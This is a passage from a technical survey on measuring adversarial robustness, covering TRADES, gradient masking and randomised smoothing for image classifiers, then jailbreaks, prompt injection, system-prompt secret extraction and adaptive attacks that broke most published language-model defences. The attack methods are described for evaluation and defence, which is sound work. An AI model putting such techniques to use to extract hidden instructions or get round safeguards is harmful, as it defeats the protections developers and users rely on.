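The natural error *R*_nat is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies. The boundary error *R*_bdy is the share that it classifies correctly but that an attack within the budget can move across a class boundary. If a network misclassifies 150 of 1,000 clean images and an attacker can fool it on 350 of the rest, its robust error is 15% + 35% = 50%.

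Neither part is easy to minimise directly, because counts of errors have no useful gradient. TRADES therefore uses a smooth substitute for each:

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(x')\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different. The first term reduces errors on clean images. The second makes the network give similar answers to the clean and attacked images, whether or not those answers are right. Suppose the network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.5 on the attacked one. The first term is then 0.22 and the divergence is 0.19. With β = 1 the two terms contribute about equally, but with β = 6 the second contributes 1.16, about five times as much as the first.

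Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at each value of β and attacked it with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 more points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. Robust accuracy must eventually fall as β grows, because a network that gives the same answer to every image makes the second term of the loss zero. The trade-off depends on the task: on handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, the same sweep raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by just 0.25 points.

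### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that robustness and accuracy conflict in a simple setting. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give a version with specific numbers. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 90% of the time. Each of *d* weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 10/√*d* times the label.

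With *d* = 10,000, each weak feature has a mean of only 0.1 in the direction of the label, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label almost every time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can shift every weak feature to a mean of 0.1 in the wrong direction, and a classifier that uses the average is then almost always wrong. The same budget cannot change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 90% accuracy with or without the attack.

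Every other classifier faces the same choice. On 10% of clean inputs, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must follow the weak features on at least nine tenths of these inputs. After the attack, the features contradict each other on 90% of inputs. These inputs look exactly like the contradictory clean ones, so the classifier still follows the weak features at least nine tenths of the time, which now gives the wrong answer. Its robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 9%.

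Zhang and colleagues offer another example, in which the input is a number between 0 and 1 and the label switches every ε. The most accurate classifier has zero robust accuracy, while one that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack. This is a poor model of photographs, because the attack changes the input's correct label, whereas people can still recognise a cat in a photograph after a change of 8/255.

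More data cannot remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in the example from Tsipras and colleagues, because that trade-off holds for every possible classifier. More data may reduce the trade-off on real images if it comes partly from having too few examples. The robustness term in TRADES doesn't use labels, so developers can apply it to unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with robust self-training, in which an ordinarily trained network labels extra images for the robust network to learn from.

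Experiments by de Jorge and colleagues give direct evidence that better training reduces the clean accuracy lost for a given level of robustness. Training with ten-step PGD gave about the same clean accuracy as the best one-step methods but higher robust accuracy, and its advantage grew with the perturbation budget. Part of the trade-off that seems unavoidable in one-step training therefore comes from using only one step to compute the attack.

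Kurakin and colleagues' evidence for larger networks is much weaker. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 0.6 points in their deeper network and 0.8 points in the standard one. Sampling error on 50,000 images is about as large as that 0.2-point difference.

### When TRADES masks gradients

The TRADES figures above come from PGD, which can overestimate the robustness of networks trained this way. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random starting points. One network had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had a higher accuracy under PGD, 28.7%, but only about half the first network's accuracy under AutoAttack, 10.4%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2%, far lower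 than PGD did, which is a strong sign of gradient masking.

Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. With batches of 256 images, they found masking in all ten runs at β = 1, in seven at β = 3 and in none at β = 6. Smaller batches and larger learning rates made it more common.

They also trained three networks at each β while lowering the learning rate during training, which is the usual practice.

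| β | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7% | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 58.6% | 28.5% | 22.9% |
| 6 | 55.7% | 29.4% | 24.4% |

Raising β from 1 to 6 strengthens the defence but lowers clean accuracy by 7 points. Under PGD, the weaker attack, the change seems to add almost no robustness, so a developer relying on PGD would choose β = 1. Under AutoAttack, however, robust accuracy is five times as high at β = 6 as at β = 1.

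Li and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the attack used in training. The attack is designed to push the network's answers for clean and altered images apart, while training pulls them together. Training can do this by making the gradients useless to the attack, much as in catastrophic overfitting, even though this attack takes ten steps rather than one. In one run with masked gradients, accuracy on attacked training images briefly rose above accuracy on clean ones.

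Developers often choose the version of a network with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, which favours versions that mask their gradients. Li and colleagues also used the gradient at PGD's last image to estimate how much further the loss could rise. When this estimate was too high, they rejected that version and added random noise to the first ten batches of the next pass through the data. On starting points that had led to masking, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%.

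Masking was rarer on CIFAR-10, where it occurred in one of six runs at β = 1 and in none at β = 3 or 6. Because masking mainly inflates the results at low β, correcting for it would make the robustness gains in the CIFAR-10 sweep by Zhang and colleagues look larger.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing allows an evaluator to study defence strength without running an attack. The defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network, and returns the most common answer. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) gives the guarantee in a simple form. If the network gives the most common answer with probability *p* > 0.5, no change smaller than

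$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

under the ℓ2 norm can alter the smoothed answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, for example 0 for 50% and 1.28 for 90%.

Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the standard procedure, which classifies 100,000 noisy copies of each image and uses a cautious lower estimate of *p*. If that estimate is 0.5 or less, the defence gives no answer. The chance of certifying an image wrongly is at most 0.1%. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the defence classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

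Raising σ has two opposing effects on *R*. It multiplies the radius, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers *p*. An invented image shows the result:

| Noise σ | Noisy copies classified correctly | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 0.52 |
| 1.0 | 60% | 0.25 |

The same trade-off appears across whole test sets. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports that, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, low noise certifies small radii with high accuracy but cannot certify large ones, while high noise certifies larger radii but with lower accuracy at small ones. With 100,000 copies, the largest radius that can be certified for any σ is 3.8σ, because the cautious estimate of *p* is 0.99993 even if every copy receives the same answer.

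This trade-off cannot be the result of a weak attack, because certified accuracy is computed without one. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Some of the fall at small radii could therefore occur because the proof underestimates robustness. As the radius approaches zero, though, certified accuracy approaches the smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean images, so a fall there reflects real errors or abstentions.

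The measured benefit of adding noise also depends on which images are averaged. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), raising the noise level σ from 0.12 to 3.00 on CIFAR-10 increased the mean certified radius of correctly classified images from 0.34 to 1.80. That mean excludes the images that the network misclassifies because of the extra noise. Counting their radius as zero would include this loss of accuracy in the mean.

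An evaluation that sweeps σ must also specify which noise it varies. Developers usually train the network on noisy images, so the training noise and the smoothing noise are separate settings. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) varies both together in one test, and in another holds the training noise at 0.5 while varying the smoothing noise. Both tests show the trade-off. In the second test, however, the network is run at noise levels it was not trained for, which can cause a loss of accuracy that retraining would remove.

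Certified radii are measured in ℓ2 distance, so they are not directly comparable with the ℓ∞ budgets used for adversarial training. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. To certify against every such change, smoothing would need noise with a σ of at least 0.46, even if the network classified every noisy copy correctly.

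## Attack and defence budgets for language models

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules, for example by giving dangerous advice. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, to make it act against its user's interests. An evaluator can still plot attack success against the strength of the attack and the defence, but has to measure all three differently.

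### What replaces the perturbation budget

PGD changes pixel values in small steps, following the gradient. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so an attack can't change a token by a small amount. With a list of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token addition to a prompt has about 10^94 possible forms. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used attack, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements for single tokens. It then runs the model on those candidates and keeps the best one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that GCG takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens.

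A jailbreak may contain any text that fits into the model's input and isn't limited to a small perturbation ε. Evaluators therefore measure attack strength by the resources the attacker uses, such as queries, computation, rounds of revision or human effort.

The judge that decides whether an answer is harmful is another source of error. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges are also models that an attack can fool. A search that uses a judge's score may find answers that the judge wrongly counts as harmful, which would overstate the attack's success.

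Language models usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. The denominator of the success rate therefore matters even more than it does for images. If an attacker makes 25 attempts on each of ten harmful requests and succeeds once on each, the success rate is 4% per attempt and 100% per request.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with four kinds of adaptive search:

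- **Gradient-based search** uses the model's gradients to choose tokens.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for successful ones.
- **Evolutionary search** keeps the best prompts and has a language model write variations on them.
- **Human attackers** competed in an online contest with more than 500 participants.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack that they expected to work best. They set no tight limit on computation, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They checked the successful attacks by hand. The table gives success rates for the automated attacks.

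| Type of defence | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
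| Check that relies on hidden information | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the material an AI agent reads, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The gap between these rates and those of adaptive attacks resembles the one found in image-classifier defences, and again comes mostly from the choice of attack.

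The rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different tasks and attacks for different defences. For Data Sentinel, success meant making the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. Because the attacks had no limit on computation, the table also does not show how much effort each one took. A defence that raises the number of queries an attack needs from a few to several thousand could still stop casual attackers, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have some value of this kind.

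On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants succeeded every time. A scenario counted as broken for the humans if any contestant broke it, so the result is good evidence that automated search misses real failures, but it does not show that a typical contestant was better than the program.

### Reasoning length as a defence setting

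Some language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can make them reason for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested longer reasoning as a defence on two OpenAI models from 2024, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They did not train the models against the attacks.

Many of the tests used mathematical problems, where an attack's success can be checked without a judge. The prompt contained a marked block of text that the model was supposed to ignore. The attacker controlled this block and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a language model that revised its attack after each failure, for up to 25 attempts.

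Attacks with more examples succeeded more often, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Instructions planted in web pages also stopped working in most settings once the model reasoned for long enough.

There were several exceptions:

- When the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer, success first rose with more reasoning and then fell. Zaremba and colleagues think that the model could not carry out the attacker's instruction with very little reasoning. Low success at the weakest setting therefore reflected a lack of ability.
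- On harmful requests, the revising attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues blame unclear rules, because the judge counted some answers as harmful that the model's own policy allowed. A judge that applied the same policy as the model would test this explanation.
- An attack that made the model reason less worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview.
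- At all but the lowest requested level of reasoning, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of responses with the longest reasoning than on those of median length.

The last exception does not contradict the general trend. Zaremba and colleagues set the requested level of reasoning, but the length of each response also depended on the input. They suggest that the model got stuck in unproductive loops. Difficult inputs could also cause both long reasoning and errors, in which case cutting the reasoning short would not help.

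Zaremba and colleagues also let an attacker replace tokens with arbitrary lists of numbers, which gradient descent can adjust smoothly. This is closer to an attack on an image, although ordinary users of a model cannot do it. The lists grew to more than 1,000 times the magnitude of those for real tokens, so they also ran a version with a limit on magnitude, much like an ε. More reasoning generally helped against this version, but it still worked well if the attacker could replace enough tokens.

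In a further test, 40 people attacked o1-preview without knowing its reasoning level. They found 20 successful prompts at each of five levels, and Zaremba and colleagues then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of the 80 prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

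An average of 11.0 attempts corresponds to a success rate of about 9% per attempt, and an average of 22.6 to about 4%. The longest reasoning therefore roughly halved the attackers' success rate per attempt. With 20 successes per level, the differences between levels 2, 3 and 4 could easily be due to chance.

The bottom row may exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. The prompts tried at level 1 had all worked at higher levels, while those tried at level 5 had all worked at lower ones. Prompts that work against a stronger setting are probably better, which would raise the figure for level 1.

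### When the attacker can read the reasoning

The o1 models hide their reasoning from users, but many openly available models show it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models with limits of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. If a model reached its limit, they cut the reasoning off and asked for the final answer. If it stopped early, they prompted it to continue.

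One test scored the final answers, and another scored only the reasoning. The table shows how the share of failed attacks changed as the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Its columns use different models as examples, so only the direction of change is comparable.

| Attack | Final answer scored | Reasoning scored |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | About 35% to 75% (QwQ-32B) | About 90% to below 20% (R1-Qwen-14B) |
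| Extracting a secret from the prompt | About 60% to 80% (QwQ-32B) | Fell by roughly 60% (R1-Qwen-14B) |
| Harmful requests | Stayed near 70% (Qwen3-8B) | Fell by 20–40% across the models |

Longer reasoning thus looks like a good defence in one column and a harmful one in the other. The definition of success causes the reversal. If a secret in the reasoning counts as a leak, each new token adds another chance of leaking it, and later tokens cannot take it back. Wu and colleagues express this as a bound. If every token has at least a probability *p* of being harmful, whatever came before it, the probability of at least one harmful token among *L* tokens is at least

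$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With *p* = 0.0001, the chance of a leak is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real models need not have such a minimum risk per token, since a model may become much less likely to leak anything once its reasoning has reached a refusal. Even without that minimum, the chance that a secret has appeared somewhere in the visible reasoning cannot fall as the reasoning gets longer. The risk in the final answer can fall, because the model can use the extra reasoning to correct itself.

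The right-hand column matters more under some threat models than others. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, and harmful instructions there can be as useful as those in the answer. For prompt injection, Wu and colleagues consider the fall less worrying, because the attacker usually wants to change what the model finally does. A model may also repeat a planted instruction in its reasoning while deciding to ignore it.

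Hiding a model's reasoning does not remove every risk. If the model can call outside tools while it reasons, a harmful call takes effect whether or not the user sees it. Wu and colleagues simulated such calls and found that the share of attacks resisted by one model, Phi-4-reason, fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. They also cite a contest in which attackers revealed the hidden reasoning of both o1 models at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

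### Model size and computation

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied how attack success changes with model size and with the computation spent on attack and defence. For most tests, they turned language models into classifiers, for example to recognise spam, which made success easy to check. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They counted success only on inputs the model had classified correctly before the attack.

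Without training against attacks, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Increasing attack computation had a much steadier effect than increasing model size, and it raised the success rate against models of all sizes.

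For adversarial training, Howe and colleagues repeatedly attacked the current model and added the resulting texts to its training data. On several tasks, five rounds of this reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given robustness, but each example took so much more computation that the total was higher.

To compare the two sides, they calculated how much attack computation *A* it took to reach a 2% success rate after the defender had spent computation *D* on training. On a plot with logarithmic scales, the relationship is close to a straight line, so

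$$A\approx kD^s$$

where *k* is a constant and the slope *s* was below 1 for every model size on the spam task. For example, if *s* = 0.5, doubling the training raises the attacker's cost by only 41%. If both sides double their spending, the attacker comes out ahead. The comparison does not cover the whole cost, however, because the defender pays for training once and the attacker pays again for each input.

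The lines for larger models were more favourable to the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack. That would require the trend to continue well beyond the models they tested.

In the single-author preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed these data to measure how the computation needed for defence grows with model size. He registered the method before looking at the results. He measured the training computation needed to reduce the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack to 10% or less. The success rate also had to stay within that limit at the next check, and clean accuracy could change by no more than two points.

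For eight Pythia models on the spam task, the computation needed for defence grew in proportion to *N*^0.60, where *N* is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much computation for defence but ten times as much for its original training. As a share of training computation, defence fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The estimated exponents for three other tasks ranged from 0.35 to 0.49.

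This result is compatible with the attacker's advantage that Howe and colleagues found, because Canale kept the number of attack steps fixed as the models grew. An attacker who runs GCG for longer can raise the success rate above 10% again. Training also varied with model size. The smallest model had 60 rounds and the largest had five, and the attack strengthened more slowly for small models. This may have inflated the small models' training compute and made the exponent too low. The estimate for the four smallest models, which received the same training, was 0.25, but its interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to be conclusive.

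Training against a weaker attack, which tries random tokens, did not meet the target at any size or with any amount of training in the data, so Canale could not estimate an exponent. GCG's lowest success rate against these models was between 15% and 35%, depending on the run. A developer who tested the models only with random tokens would have overestimated their robustness, although they had not collapsed as image classifiers do under catastrophic overfitting.

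Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models against GCG attacks that added text at the end of the prompt. The training also protected the models against BEAST, a weaker attack that adds text in the same position, but it did not reliably protect any model when GCG put its text at the beginning.

### Instructions inside the model, rules outside it

A developer can ask a model to resist attacks, or put a program around it that blocks certain outputs or actions. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared both approaches in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing AI systems. The researchers hid three secrets in the instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, and had a second copy of the model revise its attacks after each round of ten. A response scored 0.3 for each secret it contained, plus smaller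 amounts for other parts of the hidden instructions.

After 25 rounds, no defence had reached a score of 0.9, the value of all three secrets. Deep and colleagues then continued for up to 500 rounds.

| Defence | First round with a score of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's input | 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | 247 |
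| Security rules repeated at the end of the prompt | 277 |
| Fixed filter on the output | Never |
| All defences combined | Never |

The scores stayed near zero for long periods and then jumped, so a short test poorly predicted later scores. The order of the defences is less certain because the table covers one campaign for each, and a lucky attack could have changed any defence's result by many rounds.

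The combined defence without its output filter also did fairly well. Of 5,000 attacks against it, 23 revealed something, but the highest score was 0.10, which is too low for an attack that revealed even one secret. This weakens the conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, although a longer campaign might have broken this one too.

The filter's perfect record is partly a result of the test's design, because the filter blocks responses that contain pieces of the hidden instructions and the scoring program checks for much the same pieces. A response that conveyed a secret in any other form could pass the filter and still score zero. A human reader or a second kind of scorer would have made the result more informative.

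Deep and colleagues also tested newer models without added defences. GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so within 300. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have lasted longer because it defends better or because it attacks less well. The researchers did not vary the length of reasoning, so it is unclear whether the o1 results apply to these models.

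For agents that can send e-mail or move money, the rules can apply to actions. A rule that allows payments only to approved accounts blocks every other payment, however persuasive the injected text is, but it does not stop a harmful payment to an approved account. Progent, for example, checks each tool call against fixed rules, though a language model may write those rules.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Over three runs, Progent reduced the average success rate of the standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote specifically for Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

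An attacker who knows the defence can still use the standard attacks, so the lower figure shows only that the new attack was no stronger than the old ones. Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten template, and they describe their result as consistent with the idea that fixed outside rules are harder to beat, not as proof of it. Nasr and colleagues searched much more intensively for attacks on the defences they broke, so outside rules may appear stronger partly because they were tested less thoroughly.

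### Repeated attempts and zero successes

Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for repeated prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The much lower actual rate at 100 attempts suggests that some cases are much harder to attack than others. These three figures do not show that the model's failure rate would reach 100%, although Narisetty and colleagues describe it as climbing towards certainty.

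When every attempt fails, the evaluator can still calculate how high the success rate might be. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit:

$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper limit on success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
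| 250 | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

These limits are less reassuring against a persistent attacker. If the true success rate is at the limit, another campaign of the same length has a 95% chance of at least one success. A defence that withstands 5,000 attempts could therefore still be very likely to fail in the next 5,000. If the scoring method misses half of the real successes, the limit roughly doubles.

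The formula also assumes independent attempts, whereas an adaptive attacker learns from each failure. Deep and colleagues ran the output filter and the combined defence three times each, with 5,000 attacks per run. They give the total as 15,000 attacks, but six such runs make 30,000. Because each run was one connected search, it is safer to count runs than attacks. All six runs failed, which gives a 95% upper limit of 39% on the chance that a new run succeeds, assuming both defences are equally strong. For one defence alone, with three failed runs, the limit is 63%.

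Both calculations apply only to attackers like the one tested. A better search or a human expert could succeed more often, and a weaker attacker's failures don't show how much more often. If the defence is a fixed rule, the evaluator can also examine its code. A correctly written filter for an exact secret will block every response containing it, whatever the attacker writes. Even 30,000 failed attacks could not prove that. The evaluator needs a separate test to find out whether the secret can leak in another form.

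## Reporting and interpreting a robustness figure

Nobody can directly measure the true robust accuracy of a large network, but proofs give a lower bound and attacks give an upper bound. Suppose an evaluator tests a network on 1,000 images. A proof guarantees the right answer for 400 of them under every perturbation within the budget, so certified accuracy is 40%. The network classifies 620 correctly under the strongest attacks, so its accuracy under attack is 62%. Its true robust accuracy on these images is between 40% and 62%.

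The gap consists of 220 images for which nobody has found either a proof or an adversarial example, so testing more images would not narrow it. A better proof method that covers 90 of them would raise the lower limit to 49%, and a better attack that finds adversarial examples for 70 of the others would lower the upper limit to 55%.

Both limits must apply to the same network and threat model. If the evaluator also uses the same images, certified accuracy should never exceed accuracy under attack. If it does, some image has both a proof of robustness and a successful attack, and the evaluator should look for a mistake in one of them. Randomised smoothing guarantees its answers only with a stated probability, so a rare conflict is possible even without a mistake. If the images differ, certified accuracy can also be higher by chance.

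The gap between provable accuracy and accuracy under attack can be very small. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with 32.24% provable accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255. That leaves 40 of the 10,000 test images that withstood the attack but were not proven robust. But the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, and many networks without proofs do far better under attack. Carlini and colleagues note that proof methods often work only on networks designed for them. They add that a proof covers only the images tested, so the result for new images is an estimate.

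### One result for each image

Counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack can change the result completely. Here two attacks each fool a network on a different pair of images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | 50% |
| Attack B | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 50% |
| Worst result for each image | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0% |

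A reader cannot calculate the last row from the two accuracies alone. If separate attacks leave accuracies *a* and *b*, their combined accuracy lies between *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of the two. For 62% and 70%, the range is 32% to 62%. Publishing each attack's result for each image lets readers calculate the exact figure.

Carlini and colleagues say that, in practice, the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result. Reporting results for each image still prevents confusing comparisons. Suppose one defence keeps 70% accuracy under PGD and 30% under Square Attack, while another keeps 50% under each. Both average 50%, but the combined accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 30% for the first and from 0% to 50% for the second, so the published figures do not show which is more robust.

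### Sampling error, training runs and weak attacks

The test images stand in for all the images a network might meet, so the result depends partly on which images the evaluator happened to use. If measured accuracy is *p* on *n* randomly chosen images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a robust accuracy of 11%, this gives:

| Test images | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
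|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 points | 4.9% to 17.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 points | 9.1% to 12.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 10.4% to 11.6% |

Reducing the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many images. The simple formula also works badly for small samples and for accuracies near 0% or 100%. If a network gets none of 100 images right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval, which Howe and colleagues use for one of their language-model tests, gives 0% to 3.7% in that case. For 11 right answers out of 100, it gives 6.3% to 18.6%.

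Variation between training runs is a separate source of error, and testing on more images does not reduce it. Lin trained networks on CIFAR-10 from three random starting points, using ten-step PGD. Their accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 averaged 46.95%, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points. Three runs give a very rough estimate of the spread. If results are normally distributed across runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.3 to 3.4 points.

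Small improvements can be smaller than this variation. On CIFAR-100, Lin compared N-FGSM with a version that also suppresses abnormal adversarial examples, and concluded that the addition consistently improves robustness. At training budgets of 8, 12 and 16/255, the addition gained 0.25, 0.16 and 0.05 points, each no larger than the standard deviation of at least one of the two methods. Only the result at 32/255 is convincing, because N-FGSM collapsed to 0% while the other version kept 3.46%.

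*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes a TRADES setting of β = 3 as markedly superior to β = 5 for its network. Clean accuracy was about one percentage point higher with β = 3, but robust accuracy rose only from 70.98% to 71.31%, a difference of 33 images in 10,000 that another training run could plausibly reverse.

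Unlike sampling error, the error from a weak attack always makes the defence look better than it is, and testing more images does not reveal it. The robust accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All was 18.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard error of only 0.4 points, but RobustBench now lists 7.40%, after an attack with 30 restarts of Square Attack.

### Comparing two defences

Two robust accuracies are comparable only if the evaluators used the same test data and threat model, put equal effort into the attacks and reported clean accuracy.

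Training data also matters when comparing training methods. Wu, Song and colleagues trained one type of network on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and images from a diffusion model. Accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9% with real images alone and 73.8% when nine tenths were generated. A developer who trained a new method with generated images and an older one without them could therefore attribute a 17-point gain to the method when it came from the data. The source of the gain matters less to someone who is only choosing a finished network.

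To put equal effort into attacking each defence, the evaluator should adapt the attack to that defence and continue until more effort stops lowering the defence's accuracy. Running the same number of steps on each is not enough, because the same attack may work well on one defence and fail on another. For older defences, Carlini and colleagues ask authors to use the lowest accuracy anyone has since measured. If a defence claimed 99% and a later attack reduced it to 80%, a new defence should be compared with the 80% figure.

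Clean accuracy shows how much a defence reduces performance on unperturbed inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, every robust network had lower clean accuracy than its ordinary counterpart, by 4.8 to 7.8 points where the architectures matched directly.

Whether that is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. If a share *q* of inputs is under attack, average accuracy is

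$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{robust accuracy}$$

The leading network on RobustBench has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, a combination of several networks, has 95.19% and 69.71%, so it makes fewer errors overall as long as fewer than about 27% of inputs are under attack. The ordinary network on the same leaderboard, with 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy, makes fewer errors than the leading network if attacks make up less than about 1.5% of inputs. These thresholds assume that all errors are equally harmful and that the measured robust accuracies are correct. An error that lets in a malicious program may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, which would favour the more robust network.

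The ranking can also change with the perturbation budget. Suppose two defences each face the same ten images:

| | Smallest changes that cause an error | Accuracy at ε = 4/255 | Accuracy at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 2/255 on five images, 12/255 on the other five | 50% | 50% |
| Defence B | 6/255 on eight images; two wrong without an attack | 80% | 0% |

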